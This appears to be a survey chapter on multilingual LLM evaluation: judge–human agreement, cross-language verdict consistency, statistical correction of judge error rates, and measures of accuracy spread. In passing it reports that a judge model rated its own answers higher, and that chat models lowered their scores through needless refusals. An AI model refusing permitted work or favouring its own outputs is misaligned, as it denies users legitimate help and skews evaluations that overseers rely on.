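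When comparing two answers, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, but its agreement was much lower when it rated one answer at a time. The annotators agreed with each other almost as well when rating as when comparing, so the drop is not explained by rating being harder for everyone. The true gaps between GPT-4 and the annotators may be somewhat larger, because the study compared GPT-4 with the annotators' combined verdict. For single ratings, agreement was lowest in Bengali and Odia. The questions were not translations of one another, so they may account for some of the differences between languages.

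Model rankings were more reliable than single verdicts. When GPT-4 compared answers, the average Kendall's tau between its ranking of the models and the human ranking was 0.76. Marathi was among the three languages with the lowest agreement on single comparisons, yet its tau was 0.82. Each model evaluated in Marathi took part in about 220 comparisons, enough for many random errors to cancel out. For rankings based on single ratings, average tau was 0.65. In Bengali it was 0.43, which means that GPT-4 reversed the human order of about 30 of the 105 pairs of models, ignoring ties.

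Systematic errors do not cancel out. GPT-4 ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher on average than people did. When annotators found invented content in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time.

### The joint exercise of government institutes

In early 2025, AI safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested an LLM judge in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A third, unnamed model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then labelled the replies.

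| Language | Judge and human labels differed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an early summary from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, singled out Telugu and Farsi and linked the problem to a shortage of training data. The full figures only partly fit that explanation, since Japanese has the highest rate and Kiswahili one of the lowest.

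These percentages are not corrected for chance. Averaged over languages, people found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. A judge that accepted every reply would have disagreed with them about acceptability in 14.9% and 26.3% of cases, an average of 20.6%. The Japanese disagreement rate is not far below that, so the judge may have done little better in Japanese than if it had accepted every reply. Kappa or balanced accuracy would help settle this, but Vij and colleagues report neither.

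The rates may also cover different kinds of error. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases, so disagreements about acceptability alone cannot account for the 8.3% in the table. They disagreed more often about refusals, in 8% of cases on two of the three data sets. In Farsi, the judge often missed refusals that came later in a reply. Indirect refusals were common in Farsi, and Vij and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a cultural norm of politeness.

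The test prompts also differed between languages. Jailbreaking produced the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the institutes tested it, but the Cantonese and Farsi sets contained no jailbreaking prompts. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One model replied entirely in English to half the Cantonese prompts and entirely in Mandarin to another 42%. A low disagreement rate for Cantonese is therefore little evidence that the judge understands the language.

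Most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking. One person evaluated all the Farsi replies, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw an item again. Without a measure of agreement among annotators, we can't tell how much of the Japanese or Telugu disagreement came from the judge. The most common cause of disagreement does suggest errors by the judge. Some replies opened with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway, and the judge often accepted them, which makes models look safer than they are.

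*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the institutes used two judge models in their next exercise, on AI agents in July 2025, for another point of comparison. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint exercise from the network.

### Stories about five African communities

A judge that gives the same answer every time can still disagree with people. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) had language models write 199 illustrated stories about daily life with diabetes in five African communities. The stories were in English for the Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa communities, and in Portuguese for Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. Nineteen community members marked words and phrases that felt culturally right or wrong, and gave each story an overall score from 0 to 100. Five recent models, including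 GPT-5.5, scored the same stories.

The researchers compared the marked passages using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of one side's passages that the other side also marked with the reverse share. The judge's F1 with itself averaged 0.78 over three identical runs, while pairs of people averaged 0.42. Between the judge and the combined human markings, F1 was 0.09 when both passage and category had to match exactly, and 0.22 when a partial overlap was enough. The judge tended to mark whole sentences where people marked short phrases, which lowers both figures, but even when only the category had to match, F1 was 0.46.

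Agreement on the overall scores varied widely between communities. The table gives the range across the five judges. Human agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when annotators give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have little in common.

| Community | Annotators | Human agreement | Average human score | Judges' correlation with people | Judges' average minus people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
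| Hausa | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| Luo | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Kikuyu | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| AmaXhosa | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Xichangana | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

The size of the annotator pool affects these correlations. Luo and AmaXhosa annotators agreed with one another equally well, but the Luo scores are steadier because they average six people's ratings rather than two. Ochieng and colleagues put the reliability of the averaged scores at 0.91 for Luo, 0.77 for AmaXhosa and 0.66 for Xichangana. As a rough rule, noise in the human scores multiplies a judge's correlation by the square root of their reliability. A judge that would correlate at 0.80 with perfectly reliable scores would therefore reach about 0.76 for Luo, 0.70 for AmaXhosa and 0.65 for Xichangana. The actual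 AmaXhosa correlations are far lower, so noise explains only a small part of the shortfall. The AmaXhosa figures are also imprecise because they come from 40 stories and two annotators, who may not represent their community.

The Xichangana annotators agreed that the stories were poor and differed mainly on how poor, which left little variation for any judge to match. Their low agreement on exact scores cannot explain why all five judges scored those stories at least 36 points higher than they did. Every judge scored the Kikuyu stories lower than the annotators did, so subtracting a fixed number of points from a judge's scores would bring them closer to the annotators' scores for Xichangana but move them further away for Kikuyu.

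## Whether a judge gives the same verdict in every language

Comparing a judge with people requires annotators in every language, and many evaluations have none. Researchers can still check whether the judge's verdict on an answer is the same in every language. They have the judge mark parallel items in each language and treat each language's verdicts as those of a separate rater. Fleiss' kappa then measures how much these raters agree beyond chance.

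Suppose a judge marks one answer in 23 languages, which form 253 pairs. If it accepts the answer in 20 languages and rejects it in three, its verdicts match in 193 pairs (it accepts both versions in 190 and rejects both in three), so the observed agreement on that answer is 76%.

The calculation uses no human labels, so a high kappa can't show that the verdicts are right. A judge that accepted every wrong answer and rejected every right one in all 23 languages would have a kappa of 1.

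### Low kappas on correct answers

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges on five data sets covering 25 languages in total. The models judged translations, summaries, dialogue replies, and answers to reading questions and arithmetic problems, giving either a verdict of correct or incorrect or a grade from 1 to 5. The paper reports an average kappa of about 0.3, but its detailed results average lower, at 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for grades. It concludes that language models are not yet reliable judges of multilingual output.

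The study's design explains part of this. Wrong answers with the same content in every language are hard to find, so Fu and Liu gave the judges only reference answers, and the right verdict was always "correct". A good judge accepts nearly all of them, which raises chance agreement towards 100% and makes kappa depend on a few rejections. The table shows two of the results, and its agreement column is calculated from the other two columns.

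| Judge and task | Reference answers accepted | Agreement between two languages | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 79.3% | 0.54 |

GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, yet its verdicts on summaries changed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's verdicts on reading questions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw the same effect where refusals were rare. The average kappa is therefore a poor measure of how often verdicts change. The 79.3% agreement does support Fu and Liu's conclusion, because GPT-4o's verdict on a summary differed in about one language pair in five.

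Fu and Liu also compared each language with English. On reading questions, kappa between English and either Spanish or German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's kappa between English and Telugu was only 0.002. Llama accepted 64% of the arithmetic answers overall, so the low kappa probably reflects real disagreement rather than only a shortage of rejections.

Two remedies had modest effects. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa on reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32 with a general grading guide, but only from 0.21 to 0.22 with a detailed one. Fu and Liu also recommend a majority vote among three open-weight judges. They compare the vote with the least consistent judge, but it had a higher kappa than the most consistent judge in only two of ten tests.

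### Checking right and wrong answers

*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) used a more balanced test. It gave the judges 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages, each once with the right option and once with a wrong one. The wrong option was the same in every language. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. It cost about $0.03 per 1,000 answers on this test, compared with $0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1.

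| Judge | Kappa across languages | Same verdict as in English | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 82.9% |

These kappas are far above those of 2025, but the difference doesn't measure a year's progress. When half the answers are wrong, chance agreement is about 50%, so GPT-3.5's 96.1% agreement on reading questions would have given a kappa of 0.92 on such a test, close to GPT-6.1's 0.95. Marking an exam answer right or wrong with all four options in view is also a different task from judging a summary or a translation, and the two studies share no judge or data set.

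GPT-6.1's kappa largely follows from its accuracy. Because there are only two possible verdicts, its verdicts on the same answer in two languages can differ only if one of them is wrong. GPT-6.1 is wrong on 3.9% of answers in the average language, so its verdicts in two languages can differ on at most 7.8% of answers, which puts kappa at about 0.84 or above.

The judges rank differently on other tasks. GPT-6.1 had the lowest balanced accuracy of the three (79.2%) and Jev the highest (85.9%) when detecting invented content in summaries in ten languages.

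### New errors and corrected errors

If a judge's verdict in Yoruba differs from its verdict in English, either one may be wrong. Liu and colleagues could tell which because the exam questions have known answers. They sorted the changed verdicts into new errors, where the judge was right in English and wrong in the other language, and corrected errors, where it was the other way round.

In seven low-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were wrong where its English verdict was right, and 1.4% were right where its English verdict was wrong. Its verdicts therefore differed from its English ones in 11.9% of cases, and its accuracy was about 9 points lower. A consistency score measures only the sum of these two percentages, and the change in accuracy measures only their difference.

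New errors outnumber corrected ones partly because Jev was right on 93.6% of answers in English, which left few errors to correct. In the low-resource languages, about 11% of its correct English verdicts became wrong, while about 22% of its wrong ones became correct.

Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, try to use such corrections. They translate an answer into several languages, have the judge mark each version, and then show it the conflicting verdicts and reasons before it decides again. On a test of causal reasoning, this raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model from 58.6% to 63.4%. Accuracy peaked after three rounds, but consistency, measured by kappa, kept rising through all five. Some of the study's kappas are doubtful. On another test, it reports a kappa of 0.29 for GPT-4.1 at 94.6% accuracy. If the answers were balanced and identical across languages, as in the Jev study,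 that accuracy would guarantee a kappa of at least about 0.78.

Most of Jev's new errors were false acceptances, in which it accepted a wrong answer it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25% of its verdicts in low-resource languages and 1.88% in high-resource ones. Since half of all the answers were wrong, Jev newly accepted about one in six wrong answers in the low-resource languages. GPT-6.1's false acceptances made up 1.03% of its verdicts in those languages. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of right answers in every language group. Jev would therefore tend to make a tested model look better than it is in low-resource languages, and Qwen would tend to make it look worse.

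Whether a language is "low-resource" only roughly predicts how often a judge's verdicts differ from those it gives in English. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for 96.8% of answers in Albanian but 77.5% in Yoruba, though the study counts both languages as low-resource. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the answers did not help. Sending the 10% of verdicts with Jev's lowest confidence to GPT-6.1 raised accuracy across all languages from 89.6% to 92.7%.

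### Dialogues written under identical settings

A judge's verdict on a translated answer may change because the translation altered the answer. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, avoided translation by having six models write new customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They drew the industry, the customer's problem, the number of messages and other settings from the same lists with the same probabilities in each language. GPT-5 mini then graded 100 dialogues per model in each language. They argue that, because only the language varied, a change in the models' ranking from one language to another is evidence that the judge grades inconsistently across languages.

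They report that the rankings were stable for grammar, readability and fluency, but that Kendall's tau for coherence (whether a conversation makes sense as a whole) was −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. At those values, the ranking in one language would not help predict the ranking in the other.

Generating dialogues with the same settings in every language doesn't guarantee equal quality. If one model writes better Finnish than Estonian and another doesn't, even a perfect judge could rank them differently in the two languages. Chung and Freienthal acknowledge this, though they consider comparable quality more likely. Their main evidence is a similarity score that stays between 0.89 and 0.94 for all models and languages. The score compares a model's dialogues with its other dialogues in the same language, so it measures how repetitive the model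 is and can't show that its Finnish dialogues are as good as its Estonian ones. Three native speakers checked 100 Estonian dialogues, but nobody checked the Finnish or Hungarian ones. The speakers found invented words that made whole conversations incomprehensible, and customers whose names changed halfway through.

It is also doubtful that the coherence rankings changed much at all. These are the average grades that the study published:

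| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Only the top two models and the bottom two ever change places, and most of the differences between their average grades are tiny. Tau calculated from these averages is between 0.83 and 0.87 for every pair of languages. An appendix also describes the Finnish and Hungarian coherence rankings as stable, which contradicts the −0.17. The published grades suggest that the judge ranked the models for coherence in nearly the same order in all three languages.

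Rankings did change on another measure, for which GPT-5 mini inferred a dialogue's settings from its text. Tau calculated from the averages on this measure is only 0.14 to 0.20. Difficulty with less familiar languages can't be the whole explanation, because the judge recovered 62% of the settings from GPT-4.1 mini's Estonian dialogues and 37% from its English ones. The study also tested five other judges, but only on Finnish dialogues, so it can't show whether their rankings would be stable across languages.

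### How judge errors can reverse a gap

A judge with the same catch rate and false alarm rate in two languages makes the gap between their scores look smaller but keeps their order, as it does when comparing two models. If those rates differ between the languages, the order can reverse.

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are unsafe in one language and 30% in another, and that the judge catches 95% of unsafe outputs in the first language but only 60% in the second:

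| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are unsafe | 20% | 30% |
| Share of unsafe outputs the judge catches | 95% | 60% |
| Share of safe outputs it wrongly flags | 5% | 5% |
| Unsafe outputs flagged, as a share of all outputs | 19% | 18% |
| Safe outputs flagged, as a share of all outputs | 4% | 3.5% |
| Unsafe rate the judge reports | 23% | 21.5% |

The model is clearly less safe in the second language, but the judge's figures make it look slightly safer there. Testing more outputs would not correct this error, because the reported rates would still converge on 23% and 21.5%.

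A judge's pass rate can differ widely between languages. When Zhou and colleagues set a single pass mark for all languages, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, a model trained to score responses, passed 23% of responses to safety items in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although the content was the same. A common test of such models, which checks whether they pick the better of two responses, would hardly reveal the problem, because a general rise in scores lifts both responses and leaves their order unchanged. On that test, the model was right 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian.

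### Correcting the reported rates

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates in a language, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the first language, this gives (0.23 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.20, and for the second (0.215 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.30. Both results match the true rates and restore the 10-point gap between the languages.

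In practice, evaluators have to estimate the error rates from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. They need unsafe outputs to estimate the catch rate and safe ones for the false alarm rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. Here r is the reported rate, t the corrected rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The judge alone labels n outputs, and people label s safe and u unsafe ones:

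variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/s + t² × c(1 − c)/u] ÷ (c − f)²

Because of the last term, uncertainty in the labels has a larger effect when the judge is weak. In the example, c − f is 0.90 in the first language and 0.55 in the second, so the same uncertainty has a much larger effect in the second.

Suppose that in each language the judge labels 1,000 outputs and people label another 200 chosen at random. About 40 of those 200 are unsafe in the first language and about 60 in the second. The 95% margin of error is then 4.4 points for the first language, 9.4 for the second and 10.4 for the gap between them, so the corrected gap of 10 points would not be clearly different from zero.

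Ignoring the judge and using only the 200 human labels in each language would give a smaller margin, of 8.4 points. The Rogan-Gladen formula uses those labels only to estimate the judge's errors and ignores what they reveal directly about how common unsafe outputs are. A method called PPI++ uses both kinds of information:

estimated rate = unsafe rate in the human labels + weight × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the human-labelled outputs)

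The weight is larger when the judge tracks the human labels well, and close to zero when it doesn't. The best weight reduces the margin for the gap to 6.3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also found PPI++ the more dependable method, and cites *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) as showing that PPI++ is more precise for yes-or-no labels.

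To reduce the margin for this gap to 5 points, an evaluator would need about 625 human labels in each language with the Rogan-Gladen formula, or about 270 with PPI++, even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of outputs. Lee and colleagues give a lower figure, about 200 labels, for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in their example is 0, and the interval is short partly because it can't extend below zero.

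The Rogan-Gladen formula has one advantage over PPI++, which needs a labelled sample that represents the outputs under test. With Rogan-Gladen, the sample can include extra unsafe outputs, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on that sample as on the rest. Both methods treat the human labels as correct, which is a strong assumption when annotators disagree. The three Estonian speakers who judged coherence for Chung and Freienthal had a kappa of only 0.39.

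Estimating the judge's error rates in one language and using them for all saves money on human labels, but the correction can be wrong for the other languages. In the example, applying the first language's error rates to both gives corrected rates of 20% and 18.3%. The second language still looks safer, by slightly more than before the correction.

Fiedler found the same problem when comparing two models on biology questions in English. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the lead, at 14.9 points. The judge marked Gemma's answers so poorly that its catch rate was only 9 points above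 its false alarm rate. Fiedler recommends publishing this difference for each model and treating any correction with caution when the difference is small or varies between models, and the same advice applies when comparing languages.

*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that uses the scores several evaluator models give in several languages and needs no human labels. Comparing evaluators can reveal that one of them is unusually lenient in Hindi. The comparison would miss leniency that all of them share, and Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all of their eight evaluators gave some of their highest scores in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic.

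## The spread of accuracy across languages

A model usually does better in some languages than in others, even when its answers are marked perfectly. Evaluators can use different formulas to summarise those differences in one number, and the same ten accuracies can produce 99% or 64%.

### Five measures of spread

The usual measures start from one accuracy per language and give every language the same weight:

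variance = average of (accuracy − average accuracy)²

standard deviation = square root of the variance

coefficient of variation = standard deviation ÷ average accuracy

mean absolute deviation = average of |accuracy − average accuracy|

best-minus-worst gap = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The table applies them to invented results. The standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the gap are in percentage points.

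| Accuracies | Average | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Mean absolute deviation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine languages at 80%, one at 40% | 76% | 0.0144 | 12.0 | 15.8% | 7.2 | 40 |
| Five at 88%, five at 64% | 76% | 0.0144 | 12.0 | 15.8% | 12.0 | 24 |
| Thirty-nine at 80%, one at 40% | 79% | 0.0039 | 6.2 | 7.9% | 2.0 | 40 |
| Nine at 40%, one at 20% | 38% | 0.0036 | 6.0 | 15.8% | 3.6 | 20 |
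| Nine at 45%, one at 5% | 41% | 0.0144 | 12.0 | 29.3% | 7.2 | 40 |

If one language scores 40 points below the others, the gap is 40 points whether there are ten languages or forty. With forty, the standard deviation is about half as large as with ten, and the mean absolute deviation is almost three quarters smaller, because the weak language is a smaller share of the total.

The variance, standard deviation and coefficient of variation cannot distinguish a model that is very weak in one language from a model that is moderately weak in half of them, as the top two rows show. The mean absolute deviation is larger for the model with five weak languages, and the gap is larger for the model with one very weak language.

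Because the gap depends on only two languages, a fault in one language's results can produce most of it. On the MGSM arithmetic problems, Peter and colleagues first measured 97.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in English and 82.4% in French, a gap of 15.2 points. No other language was below 90.4%. A better marking script alone cut the gap to 6.4 points, and correcting items then cut it to 1.2.

Adding languages to a test can widen the gap between the best and worst languages but never narrow it. In the 31-language test by Hupkes and Bogoychev, GPT-4o's scores on its best six languages already differed by more than 10 points, and the gap across all 31 was 48.8 points. Gaps from tests with different numbers of languages are therefore hard to compare.

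The measures also respond differently to the level of accuracy. If a harder test halves every accuracy, the standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and the gap also halve, the variance falls to a quarter, and the coefficient of variation stays the same. If every accuracy instead drops by 35 points, only the coefficient of variation changes. It nearly doubles in the table, from 15.8% to 29.3%, because the same standard deviation is divided by a lower average.

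The coefficient of variation of accuracy can hide large relative differences in error rate when accuracy is high. If a model is 98% accurate in one language and 96% in another, the coefficient is about 1%. But the model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and the coefficient of variation of the error rates is 33%. The standard deviation is 1 percentage point for both accuracy and error rate.

### Why 1 minus the variance looks high

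The 2024 multilingual score of Faisal and colleagues, 1 minus the variance, cannot fall below 75%. The exact limit depends on the model's average, because squaring an accuracy between 0 and 1 can't make it larger:

variance = average of the squared accuracies − (average accuracy)²

variance ≤ average accuracy − (average accuracy)² = average accuracy × (1 − average accuracy)

A model that averages 10% accuracy therefore scores at least 91%, however unevenly it performs across languages. On a test with two options per question, where guessing gives 50%, accuracies should stay between about 0.5 and 1. This halves their range and cuts the largest possible variance from 0.25 to 0.0625, so the minimum score is about 94%.

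NeMo's results show how much information the formula leaves out. With ratings sorted into three bins, its accuracy averages 51.77% across the ten standard varieties.

| Standard variety | Accuracy | Distance from average | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.5% | +11.73 | 137.6 |
| Bengali | 60.9% | +9.13 | 83.4 |
| Arabic | 57.8% | +6.03 | 36.4 |
| Cantonese | 57.4% | +5.63 | 31.7 |
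| Norwegian Bokmål | 56.4% | +4.63 | 21.4 |
| Central Oghuz (Turkic) | 53.9% | +2.13 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 53.7% | +1.93 | 3.7 |
| Latvian | 53.0% | +1.23 | 1.5 |
| Central Kurdish | 34.0% | −17.77 | 315.8 |
| Northern Sotho | 27.1% | −24.67 | 608.6 |

The squared distances add up to 1,244.6, and dividing by ten gives a variance of 124.46 squared percentage points. With accuracies written as fractions, the variance is 0.012446 and the score is 0.98755, which matches the published 98.75% apart from rounding. The units matter because subtracting 124.46 from 1 would give a meaningless score of about −123.

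The same ten accuracies give very different scores when another measure takes the place of the variance:

| Measure of spread | Value | 1 minus the value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0124 | 98.75% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.085 | 91.5% |
| Standard deviation | 0.112 | 88.8% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.215 | 78.5% |
| Best-minus-worst gap | 0.364 | 63.6% |

Some statistical software divides by one less than the number of languages, the usual choice when the languages are a sample from a larger set. For NeMo, dividing by nine instead of ten gives 98.6%.

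Northern Sotho accounts for 49% of NeMo's variance, and Northern Sotho and Central Kurdish together account for 74%. Without Northern Sotho, the variance would have been about half as large, but the score would have risen only from 98.75% to 99.37%. The gap would have fallen only from 36.4 to 29.5 points, because accuracy in Central Kurdish is also low.

Unusually high accuracy in one language raises the variance, just as unusually low accuracy does. English accounts for 69% of the variance for Aya-23, which scored 61.2% in English and between 45.6% and 51.7% in the other nine standard varieties. Lowering its English accuracy to match the rest would improve its consistency score without helping speakers of any other language.

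The formula also compresses differences between models. Aya-23's multilingual score is 99.81%, about 1 point above NeMo's. If the score were calculated as 1 minus the gap, Aya-23 would score 84.4%, about 21 points above NeMo. Aya-23 is steadier under both formulas, but a reader who saw only the published scores could easily dismiss the difference.

### Equally good or equally bad

A model can have a low spread because it does well in every language or because it fails in every language. Hupkes and Bogoychev's results include a clear example. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer word for word after some clean-up. The last three columns below are calculated from the margin of error that the paper gives for each average.

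| Model | Average | Gap | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | 1 − variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | 34.8 | 8.1 | 23% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | 39.2 | 7.5 | 22% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | 48.8 | 10.0 | 30% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base version | 19.7% | 28.4 | 6.4 | 33% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | 2.5% | 8.0 | 1.9 | 77% | 99.96% |

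The chat version of Qwen has such a low average that there is little room for a gap between languages. It also has the smallest standard deviation and an almost perfect 1 minus variance. Only the coefficient of variation ranks it as the most uneven model. Its base version, which lacks the extra training for conversation, scored far higher and had a gap more than three times as large. Hupkes and Bogoychev attribute the weak results of chat models partly to needless refusals and answers in the wrong format. Such failures can lower scores in every language and so hide differences in the model's knowledge across languages.

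The measure determines which of the top three models looks most even across languages. Gemini has a smaller gap than Llama between its highest and lowest accuracy, but Llama has a smaller standard deviation, so its scores are mostly closer together.

A model that fails a multiple-choice test in every language scores near chance in all of them. One of the tests that Han and colleagues translated into 61 languages asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives 33.3%. The small model Gemma 3 1B averaged 32.7%, so it was probably guessing in every language. Its average was only 0.2 points from its English score. Qwen3 14B had a similarly small gap of 0.9 points, but it averaged 81.6%.

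Chance also makes gaps look smaller when only some languages are near it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) used a test on which guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 98.9% in the languages with the most training data, while all the tested models scored between 60% and 69% in those with the least. That is a difference of 30 to 39 points for Gemma. An evaluator can rescale the accuracies so that guessing counts as 0:

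rescaled accuracy = (accuracy − chance accuracy) ÷ (1 − chance accuracy)

Gemma's 98.9% becomes 97.7%, and the range from 60% to 69% becomes 20% to 38%. The difference between them doubles to 60 to 78 points.

Spread can also be low when accuracy is high. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested models on algorithmic tasks of adjustable complexity in English and six other languages. On the simplest tasks, accuracy was close to 100% in every language, and gaps appeared only at intermediate complexity. This pattern is consistent with the maximum possible variance, which is 0 when average accuracy is 0% or 100% and largest when it is 50%. An evaluator testing whether a model is weaker in Tamil than in English therefore needs questions that the model can answer only some of the time.

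Reporting the accuracy level with the spread prevents most of these misreadings. Hupkes and Bogoychev recommend reading the gap together with the average, and *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports both accuracy in the target languages and the gap, each with a 95% confidence interval.

### Local questions and translated questions

The spread also depends on the questions' topics. Native speakers wrote local questions for Hupkes and Bogoychev based on the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language. These questions covered topics that annotators rated as locally relevant, such as a singer little known abroad. Translators also put the English set into the other 30 languages to allow a comparison on the same questions.

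The two sets gave almost the same average for the best models and the same ranking of all 11 models, but quite different results for individual languages. Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored up to 22 points higher on one set or up to 14 points higher on the other. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rank correlation between the two sets' language scores was only 0.54. A developer trying to improve the weakest languages could therefore pick different ones depending on the set.

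Local questions can differ in difficulty between languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect this of the Tagalog ones. To separate the difficulty of the questions from the models' skill in each language, they also had the local questions translated into English and tested the models on the translations. When languages were ranked by average score, the Bengali questions rose from 26th place to 4th after translation, so the models knew many of the answers but could not give them in Bengali. The Russian questions fell from 7th to 21st.

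Most languages moved only a few places, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. If the differences had come only from the models' command of each language, asking everything in English should have removed them. Part of the spread on local questions therefore comes from the questions themselves or from how well the models' training data covers the topics. The 34.8-point gap thus overstates how much worse Gemini handles its weakest language. This inference is less certain for topics that models learned only from text in the local language, because the models may be unable to recall that knowledge in English.

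### Results from 2026

The strongest models now have much smaller gaps on some demanding tests. *HealMed* (2026) translated 1,000 medical examples into nine languages and had two medical experts review every translation. For the multiple-choice and sentence-comparison tasks, it defines the resource gap as average accuracy in six higher-resource languages minus average accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, had the highest accuracies and the smallest gaps, from 1.9 to 5.5 points. They averaged between 79% and 84% in the three lower-resource languages, so their gaps were not small because of poor performance in every language.

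Accuracy was less even across languages for open models. Qwen2.5 72B and Gemma 3 27B had almost the same overall accuracy, 65.0% and 65.3%, but the gap between higher-resource and other languages was 26.8 points for Qwen and 9.7 points for Gemma. These figures imply that Qwen's accuracy was about 74% in the higher-resource languages and 47% in the others, while Gemma's was about 69% and 59%. The better model for a hospital depends on which languages its patients speak.

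Grouping languages hides differences within each group. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy was 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same loss as in Japanese and Chinese. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Because the resource gap averages Thai with Swahili and Zulu, it is only about 13 points, less than half the difference between English and Zulu.

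Replacing the original machine translations with the experts' versions changed accuracy by an average of 3.8 to 5.8 points in the three lower-resource languages, sometimes up and sometimes down. These changes are about as large as the proprietary models' resource gaps, so an evaluator who used unreviewed translations could not tell whether such a gap came from the model or from the test.

Gaps are larger for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap between English and the average of the other languages, 8.8 points, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 9.1. Qwen 3.6 35B had the largest, 18.4 points. But Gemini also had the lowest success rates of the three frontier agents, both in English and in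 the other languages, so choosing among those three by gap alone would favor the agent that solved the fewest tasks.

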